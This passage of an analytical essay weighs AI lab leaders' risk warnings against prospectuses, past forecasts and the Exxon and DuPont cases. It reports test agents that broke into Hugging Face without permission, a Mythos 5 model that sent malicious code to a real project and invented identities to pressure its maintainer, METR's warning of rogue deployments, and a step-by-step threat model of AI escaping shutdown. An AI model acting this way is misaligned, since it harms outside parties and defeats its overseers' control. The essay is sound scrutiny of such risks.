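This makes a risk's presence on the list weak evidence. If careful lawyers included a serious danger 98 per cent of the time and a remote one 90 per cent of the time, its inclusion would have a likelihood ratio of 1.09 and would raise a 10 per cent belief that the danger is serious to 10.8 per cent. Its omission would have a ratio of 0.2 and would lower the same belief to about 2 per cent. Outsiders would therefore have learned more if Anthropic had left existential risk out.

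Much of the list has nothing to do with catastrophe. Anthropic also warned about losing key staff, depending on a few large customers, local opposition to data centres, and the public coming to regard AI systems as sentient. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long and varied list of risks.

When SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, listed its shares in June, risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus, or at most about 15 per cent. This suggests that AI companies don't all produce lists as long as Anthropic's. But SpaceX also launches rockets and runs satellites, and its lawyers and ownership structure differ from Anthropic's. The length can also change between drafts. The version of Anthropic's prospectus that circulated in September had 80 pages of risks, according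 to the Los Angeles Times. It would be fairer to compare Anthropic's passages on loss of control with whatever SpaceX wrote about the same danger.

The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that Anthropic used to risk little by talking about existential risk, and even helped its brand, whereas it can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. Liability is a good reason to trust what Anthropic says there about its accounts or contracts. It is a weaker reason to trust a warning, because companies face much greater legal penalties for leaving out dangers than for overstating them. It matters little for a warning about extinction itself, since no shareholders or courts would be left afterward. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. The lawyers were more likely thinking of smaller disasters, and of the regulation that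 might follow an accident at any AI company.

Amodei's essays probably also forced them to include the warning in the prospectus. Once a chief executive has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, leaving it out would strengthen the case of any investor who later sued. The warning therefore partly repeats his earlier ones, and an outsider shouldn't count it as new evidence of the danger.

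The warning didn't obviously cost Anthropic money either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that investors wanted several times as many shares as the company was offering. The final price of $83 was above Anthropic's announced range of $70 to $78. Investors may have dismissed the warnings as routine legal language, or may have known about them for years.

The warnings' appearance in an SEC filing also doesn't mean that the SEC checked them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. SEC staff do ask companies to clarify or support their statements. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) compares the first confidential draft with the public version to find changes that may reflect such requests,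 although some changes reflect new events or managers changing their minds.

Outsiders could apply the same technique to the passages on AI risk. The first draft dates from June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's September essay. If Anthropic described loss of control the same way before and after those events, it had already stated that view in a document the public could not then see. If the passage grew only after September, the company was probably revising it to match what its chief executive had said. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment of 2 November added new material on AI safety.

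OpenAI has not published the draft prospectus it submitted in June. When it does, readers will be able to compare Altman's public warnings with what his company tells investors. If OpenAI or Anthropic stays silent before then, the reason may be legal. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions in October because securities rules restrict what a company may say publicly during a share sale.

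### What Anthropic told Congress

The theory of regulatory capture predicts that a lab will try to frighten legislators. Anthropic did the reverse at least once. After its models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz quotes the sentence in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, taking it from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, and notes that the company later walked it back.

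In his September essay, by contrast, Amodei described the incidents at Anthropic as similar to the swarm at OpenAI but less serious, and used them as part of his case for slowing down. The two accounts are not strictly contradictory, because a badly configured test and a model that goes too far can both contribute to a break-in. But the letter's account, which Anthropic gave to the people who could regulate it, makes the problem sound like a technical setup error. The letter is evidence against a deliberate campaign to alarm Congress. It also suggests that Anthropic's candour about its own failures varies with the audience, which is a reason to prefer the logs of an incident to any description of it.

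A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress fits the theory of capture better. Calvin objects that it would have overridden significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Amodei replied to Calvin by listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and pointed out that a critic could invent an ulterior motive for each. He has a point, but those decisions concern the company's sincerity in general, and a legislator can learn more about what Anthropic means by regulation from the clauses it drafted.

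### Warnings from before the companies existed

A person's earlier statements can predate their financial incentive. In October 2013 Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, took part in a recorded discussion of the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI that surpasses human intelligence. He took his first job at an AI company about a year later, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. The recording shows that he took the subject seriously when he had nothing to sell. It is weaker evidence that he feared AI, since people can discuss an organization's strategy without sharing its views.

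Musk's early statements were plainer. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that October he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, though he said this was to keep an eye on the technology. He didn't found xAI until 2023.

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At the time he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology, and said that ideally regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

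These statements support Alexander's point that the leaders did not make up the danger to sell their products. But believing something early doesn't make it correct, and in 2014 nobody had seen a system that could break into another company's computers. The three early warnings also count for little more than one, because they were not independent. Altman and Musk both recommended Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Altman thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts of his posts.

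People can also voice a long-held belief when it suits their interests. Musk incorporated his AI company in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Less than two weeks later, the open letter asking for a six-month pause appeared with his signature. He had worried about AI for nearly nine years, so he may well have meant it, but a pause would also have given a new company like his time to catch up.

Altman has believed that AI is dangerous for over a decade, through several changes in his own interests, but his proposals about regulation have changed with politics. In 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency. In May 2025, under an administration that disliked such rules, he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released their models. In 2026 he was again warning of danger. This difference is another reason to give his warnings more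 weight than his proposals about regulation.

### People who feared AI chose to build it

The founders' early concern supports their sincerity, but it creates another problem, because it was part of the reason they founded these companies. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders said they had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose founders were worried about who would control advanced AI. The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023 and found that dread was a dominant theme. Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable restaurant whose kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

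Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers feared a catastrophe in 2014, and that 5 of those 100 went on to found a leading lab because they wanted careful people in charge, while only 1 of the other 900 did so. Five of the six founders would then be worried, compared with a tenth of the field, even if the danger were imaginary. So if fear led people to build AI, we can't conclude that AI must be dangerous because even the people who build it are afraid.

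In the two-type model, early concern raises the probability that a leader is sincere but may leave the gap between h and f small, because a leader who made up his mind in 2014 might give the same warning in 2026 whatever his engineers found. Later changes in his view are more informative. In 2016 Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used a cleaning robot as its running example and argued that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. In January 2026 he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, and by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

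His growing alarm suggests he was responding to what he saw. This would be stronger evidence if his interests had stayed the same, but Anthropic grew from nothing into one of the most valuable companies in the world. He could help outsiders by saying which results changed his mind and which would make him less worried.

### Private statements and the case of Exxon

People have less reason to perform in private, so internal documents can show whether a leader believes what he says in public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He added that the proposed organization would "aggressively support all regulation". The email, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, matches what Altman was writing on his blog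 at the time. But Altman had reason to perform in the email too, because he was proposing a project to a rich man who was well known to fear AI, and who went on to fund it.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that employees of AI companies doubt whether their employers can safely release their best internal models. Employees with shares gain when their company sells a new model, so voicing this doubt goes against their financial interest. The doubt is also narrower than a prediction of extinction and easier to test, since evaluators could examine the models. But like the staff who spoke publicly about Coxon's warnings, these employees chose to talk, so the report doesn't show how common the doubt is.

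The best-known case of private documents being more accurate than public statements comes from the oil industry. "Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on how they were scored. On average the scientists expected about 0.2 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, close to what happened. Meanwhile the company stressed in its advertisements how uncertain the science was, and in 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier.

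Exxon had not kept all of this secret, since its scientists published many of their forecasts in academic journals. But it told the public something different from what it told specialists, and outsiders can look for the same kind of gap in AI. Exxon wanted to sell oil, and it erred on the side of reassurance. If lab leaders exaggerate in public to attract attention, their internal forecasts should be less alarming than their speeches. The forecasts should be more alarming if leaders play down the danger to protect sales, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did in its prospectus. The private material that has come out so far fits the second pattern better, although nearly all of it reached the public through leaks or lawsuits.

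The comparison with Exxon has limits. Exxon's private forecasts were right because its scientists used sound physics, and temperature measurements could later settle the matter. A worried message in an office chat is candid but may still be wrong. The closest equivalent to Exxon's forecasts at an AI company would be a dated internal forecast of what the next model will be able to do, or a complete count of the times its agents went beyond their instructions.

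Exxon's early documents drew wide attention only in 2015, when journalists reported on them decades after the scientists wrote them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may bring out comparable records much sooner. The state's lawyers will look for messages in which staff admitted knowing about a danger, and OpenAI's lawyers will look for messages that show care, so the most quotable emails will become famous. The forecasts and incident counts will probably get less attention, but they are the records that outsiders could check against what happened.

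## Checking how earlier warnings turned out

The driver could also ask how the mechanic's past recommendations turned out. Customers who ignored his advice can tell her whether their brakes failed, but those who followed it threw the old pads away and will never know how long they would have lasted. Some of the lab leaders' forecasts have now passed their dates. Outsiders can check them, but if people acted on a warning, it is similarly hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

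### How to score a forecast

Before looking up what happened, an outsider should write down what the speaker claimed, the date by which it should come true, and what observation would show that the claim was right. Someone who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a reading of the words that fits it. The outsider should copy the wording from the original statement, because people often remember a warning as bolder than it was.

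If the speaker gave probabilities, the outsider can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each forecast, she subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

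In an invented example, three executives forecast the same five accidents, and two of the accidents happen. The first gives every accident a 90 per cent chance and scores (2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 5 = 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by giving each a 50 per cent chance. The second gives every accident a 40 per cent chance and scores 0.24. His forecasts match the overall rate but don't distinguish the accidents that happen from those that don't. The third gives an 80 per cent chance to the two that happen and 20 per cent to the others, and scores 0.04.

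The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if he says so, and a worse score of 0.25 if he says 90 per cent.

Lab leaders seldom attach both a probability and a date to a claim, but Amodei did so in March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he says he is "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models will match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. At 75 per cent, his Brier score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. Outsiders would need dozens of such forecasts to tell skill from luck.

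### Why warnings are hard to score

Most warnings, like Amodei's September forecast, are about what "could" happen, so they can only be partly checked. Outsiders can score what the leader said about a model's abilities, but should mark the rest as untestable instead of counting it for or against him.

A warning can also prompt the action that averts the harm, so it helps to look for cases where nobody took the precaution, such as a competitor releasing a similar model without it.

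Another problem is that people can pick false alarms or successes from the same record to suit their view of a leader. Leaders also judge their own predictions. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced "about as I expected", plus or minus a year or two. That is a wide margin over the three years they were discussing. A fairer method is to choose a source in advance, such as one speech or one year of interviews, and score every dated claim in it.

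To estimate how often a leader warns when a danger is real (h in the two-type model), an outsider must also count the real dangers the leader didn't mention, which even a complete list of his warnings omits. That rate would be 100% for a leader who warned of everything.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords). Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, was one of the paper's seven authors, so the warning is part of his record as well as OpenAI's.

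The columnist Parmy Olson treats the episode as an early case of selling through fear. She wrote in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026) that OpenAI held GPT-2 back "because it was too dangerous" and that "nothing happened" when the company eventually released it. OpenAI's own wording was milder, citing concerns about malicious use and calling the decision an experiment. The company admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and said that other researchers could reproduce the model.

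OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. MIT Technology Review put the first release at 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next at about a quarter. In August 2019, Irene Solaiman and colleagues described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions, and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. It published the full model that November.

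OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do. As for harm, Olson's "nothing happened" is close to the truth, and withholding the model probably doesn't explain it, because five other groups had the full version within months. (Some of them also released theirs in stages.)

AI now helps attackers create convincing phishing messages, a security manager told ITPro in *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. This doesn't show that OpenAI was merely early, because its 2019 decision concerned GPT-2. If a warning counted as correct whenever something similar eventually happened, hardly any warning could fail. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on different grounds, arguing that developers should consider misuse before they release anything. That can be good policy even if the feared misuse never happens.

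### Who writes the code

In the same March 2025 talk, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The deadline for the first forecast was therefore 10 September 2025, and for the second, 10 March 2026. He didn't say whose code he meant, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy, so he probably meant the code that programmers in general produce.

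On that reading, he was wrong about the first date. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30 per cent of the code the company's engineers submitted included AI suggestions. For him to be right, the rest of the industry would have had to go far beyond Google within five months, and there is no sign that it did.

That October, Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Anthropic's later figure makes even this doubtful. In "When AI builds itself", published in June 2026, the company said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. Unless Anthropic had changed how it counted, one of the world's heaviest users of AI could not confirm that AI wrote 90 per cent of its code fourteen months after the forecast.

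But according to the same Anthropic post, Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who believed Amodei but allowed an extra year or more would have predicted Anthropic's engineering more accurately than someone who expected little to change. His error also suited his interests, because Anthropic sells a coding tool and customers have more reason to buy it if they think programming by hand is nearly over.

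Another forecast from that talk did better. Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year. At that level, a model could give an unskilled person serious help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the matching protections for Claude Opus 4, saying it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the level. The forecast deserves only modest credit, because Anthropic defined the level and judged whether the model had met it. Still, anyone who scores the talk should count both forecasts.

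### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, that is, between May 2026 and May 2030. He repeated the warning about jobs in January 2026, with the same range of one to five years. An outsider should keep the original dates, because if each repetition moved the deadline, it would never arrive.

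Olson thought the claim fitted the evidence badly. She cited a survey of 6,000 executives in the US and Europe, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in March 2026. In it, 90 per cent of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment over three years. But she was writing a month before the period covered by the claim began. Since then, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. This gap is far smaller than the half claimed, and other causes may explain part of it.

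The forecast is still unresolved, but outsiders can agree on a test now, such as whether employment in a fixed list of junior office jobs falls by half relative to other work by May 2030. A smaller fall would not quite refute Amodei, who said "could", but it would count against him for choosing such a striking number.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at such work. The company expected other developers to have similar models before long, with consequences that "could be severe". Under the project, a group of large companies and software maintainers used the model to find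 and repair flaws first.

Many people took Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos as advertising. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security researcher, said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable. Altman called Anthropic's messaging "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Anthropic did have something to sell, since it planned to charge the project's participants once their free credits ran out. Altman's remark shows that he was willing to contradict a rival's warning, which makes his agreement with Amodei five months later somewhat more informative.

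The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

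The simulation was easier than a real attack. The network had no defenders watching it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had given it access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent.

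By May a newer version of the model had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first to finish AISI's other simulation, in which the April version had got stuck. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's prediction that others would soon catch up came true within weeks for at least one competitor. AISI's results also don't fit the idea that ordinary models were already as good, although Schneier was talking about finding flaws and the simulation tested carrying out a whole attack.

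The evidence for Anthropic's own claim about thousands of flaws is more mixed. Its *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6 per cent of the checked findings to be genuine flaws and confirmed 62.4 per cent as high or critical.

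*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Patrick Garrity, 2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 as fixed. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, but the software's maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, so he has a stake too, but readers can check his counts against the ledger.

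If the maintainers' ratings are typical, at most about 3,500 of the 6,202 findings would be serious, and fewer if many are not flaws. "Thousands" is therefore probably still accurate. But the model's severity ratings were too high, and Anthropic had announced the findings before people outside the project could examine most of them. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was still withholding the details.

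### Capability and harm

So far, attackers have made little visible use of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools (1.3 per cent), about the usual rate. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that by August Project Glasswing's findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack.

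This is reassuring about the flaws that defenders found, but Anthropic was worried about those that attackers might find. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw doesn't report it, so the flaw would probably not be among the 1,061. Joos also reports that half of first confirmed attacks now come within 80 days of a flaw's disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier.

Broader counts show little sign of a surge either. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before, though only the last five months came after the Mythos announcement. The AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks did not enable any new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that AI mostly helped attackers with their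 existing methods in the first half of the year. Most intruders still get in through old flaws and weak passwords, so they may not need a model like Mythos Preview.

Some of the year's best-known AI break-ins were carried out by the companies' own test agents, a risk that Anthropic's April announcement did not discuss. In July, Mythos 5, a later model, sent malicious code to a real software project during a test and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the test from one point in the record, the model began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The announcement had warned about misuse by people, so a list of warnings that came true or failed would leave this incident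 out.

AI labs and their leaders have a fairly good record on capability. OpenAI was right about GPT-2, AISI supported the most important part of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, and Amodei foresaw the direction of AI coding but expected the changes sooner than they came. Outsiders therefore have some reason to believe a lab leader's prediction about what models will be able to do next year, and to expect it to come true somewhat later.

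Outsiders can learn much less from the record so far on harm. GPT-2 did no notable damage, the forecast about jobs is still unresolved, and models like Mythos Preview have not led to severe consequences within eight months. The leaders gave no date for most of the harm they warned about and took precautions against some of it, so these results don't show that they exaggerate. But a capability leads to harm only if someone misuses it or the model acts on its own, and defences then fail. The leaders have no comparable record of predicting those steps. Warnings of existential risk depend on them, so Amodei's successes in forecasting capabilities should add little weight to his warnings about catastrophe.

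### Warnings that have not yet fallen due

Several recent warnings will let outsiders check the companies' predictions about harm as well as capability. Infostart's *Vészjósló figyelemeztetés* (2026) reports that Anthropic's security researchers said in October 2026 that AI agents might learn within months to spread through networks by themselves, starting with poorly protected devices such as smart refrigerators. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* cites Axios as reporting that many industry insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within six to twelve months. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years.

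| Who warned, and when | Claim | Falls due | Capability or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models will match Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 | Capability |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Harm |
| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, February 2026 | AI could automate all professional tasks | August 2027 | Capability |
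| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Capability |
| Industry insiders, October 2026 | A catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack | April to October 2027 | Harm |
| Anthropic's researchers, October 2026 | Agents may learn to spread by themselves | "Within months" | Capability |
| NCSC, November 2026 | AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure | November 2028 | Harm |

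Some of these claims need a more precise test before their dates arrive. "Catastrophic" is vague, so an outsider might require at least $10 billion in damage and an official finding that AI agents carried out most of the attack. Without the second condition, the test could count attacks that involved no AI agents, such as NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that the US government estimated caused about $10 billion in damage.

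The NCSC's forecast is a useful comparison because the agency has no shares to sell, although a frightening threat may help its budget. Outsiders should also score the people who dismiss the warnings. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's September scenario "far-fetched", and the simulated-network test could show which of them was right.

### The ozone layer and the cost of cybercrime

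The record of AI warnings is short, but other industries have also gained from public alarm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. For more than a decade DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the need for strict rules. In September 1986 it backed international limits, and a year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

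James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997), in "There's Money in the Air", attributed the change partly to DuPont's commercial interests. The company was developing substitutes that would cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes and also bind DuPont's foreign competitors.

DuPont followed its profits both when it resisted regulation and when it supported it in 1986, but the chemistry was the same throughout. Measurements over Antarctica had already shown severe ozone loss by then, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. A sceptic who called DuPont's 1986 position regulatory capture would have had a point about its motives, but would have been badly wrong to infer that the hazard was invented.

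The ozone case also shows how to check a warning that people acted on. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without limits on CFCs and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. They could do this because scientists understood the chemistry well. Nobody has a comparable model of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April.

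Companies that sell computer security gain when people fear cybercrime, and for years they published large estimates of its cost. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley (2011), two researchers at Microsoft, examined such estimates in "Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys". Many came from asking a sample of people how much they had lost and scaling the answers up to a whole population. In a survey of 1,000 adults in a country of 200 million, each answer represents 200,000 people, so a single claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national total, whether or not it is true.

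Exaggerated answers don't cancel out either, because nobody can report a loss below zero to offset them. Florêncio and Herley found that in most of the surveys a small minority of answers dominated the total, and one or two people could account for more than half of it. Cybercrime was real, but the surveys could not show how much it cost. Project Glasswing's announcement includes a figure of this type, a global cost of perhaps $500 billion a year, though Anthropic says the cost is hard to estimate.

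DuPont and the security companies each stood to gain if people took a threat seriously. DuPont's position turned out to rest on a real hazard, while little evidence supported the security companies' numbers. An outsider who knew only their motives could not have told which warning was sound. She would have needed to know that chemists had measured the ozone loss with instruments, while the survey researchers had relied on people's unverified reports of what they had lost.

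These two cases don't show that such warnings are true about half the time. They are well known partly because their outcomes were so clear and make a neat contrast. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, one true warning and one false one would be compatible with anything from about 1 to 99 per cent of such warnings being true. To find the real rate, a researcher would have to list the warnings in which industries had a stake, including the forgotten ones, before looking at how they turned out.

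## Finding evidence that does not rest on the speaker's word

When someone claims to confirm or refute a lab leader's warning, outsiders should ask who chose that person, who pays them, and whether the company let them examine everything relevant. The companies decide who sees their newest models, so people with the fewest ties to the companies tend to know the least about what is coming.

The table lists the main sources, roughly from the most to the least independent.

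| Source | Tie to the companies | Claims they can help to test |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed in an incident | Usually none | Whether it happened, and what damage it did |
| University researchers who answer surveys | Often none, though some have had grants or jobs | Whether people without shares are worried too |
| Government testers | Taxpayers pay them, but companies usually choose whether to submit a model | What a model can do on a set task |
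| Evaluators whom a company admits | The company grants access and may limit what they publish | How models behave inside the company, and how fast research is moving |
| Former employees | Past pay, friendships and sometimes shares | What the company knew, and whether it followed its own rules |

None of these people can measure the chance of extinction. They can check smaller claims on which a warning of extinction depends.

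### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders can check the July 2026 break-in better than almost anything else in Amodei's September essay, because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all reported on it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that agents it was testing had probably carried it out. The researchers running the test had not known, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, also published reports. METR counted about 1,200 agents and found that about 700 had joined the attack.

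These organizations had different interests. Hugging Face had to tell its customers that its security had failed, and OpenAI had to admit that it had lost track of its own agents. If OpenAI had played down the damage, Hugging Face could have used its own records to contradict it. The reports are not fully independent, because METR and Redwood presumably got the agents' messages and reasoning from OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* lists its investigation under a title that calls it "brief". But nobody needs to trust Amodei to accept that hundreds of agents worked together to attack a real company without their developer's permission.

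Since July, sceptics can no longer reasonably say that models misbehave only in scenarios that researchers contrived, such as the fictional blackmail test. METR had given some warning in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make these deployments very robust, but expected this to change substantially within months.

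Extinction would require much more than the break-in. To kill everyone, AI agents would have to act against their developers' wishes on a large scale, survive attempts to shut them down, obtain some means of killing people everywhere, and overcome people's defences. The break-in is strong evidence that agents can do the first. It is weaker evidence that they can survive a shutdown attempt, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, and it is almost no evidence about the rest.

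Suppose that before July a listener gave a 50 per cent chance to large-scale disobedience and a 30 per cent chance to each of the three further steps, provided the steps before it had happened. Her estimate for the whole sequence would have been 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1.4 per cent. If the break-in made her 95 per cent sure about disobedience and changed nothing else, her estimate would rise to about 2.6 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but with any figures, confirming one step can remove only the doubt about that step. She had already given disobedience even odds, so confirming it could at most double her estimate.

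Insiders and critics have both tried to fill in the missing steps. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the next step, from computers to a deadly disease, is harder. He told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that so many things have to go right in such work that it would be more likely to fail than succeed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that they added that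 this could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. A general claim that AI could cause extinction fails that test. Coxon, who resigned over the danger, admits he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". But people can test several of the steps that would lead to extinction separately, and a leader who wants outsiders to believe the warning could say which step he thinks is closest.

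### What 1,580 researchers said

Surveys can show whether people who own no shares in the labs have the same worries as the leaders. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known series of these surveys since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the fourth round, conducted in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

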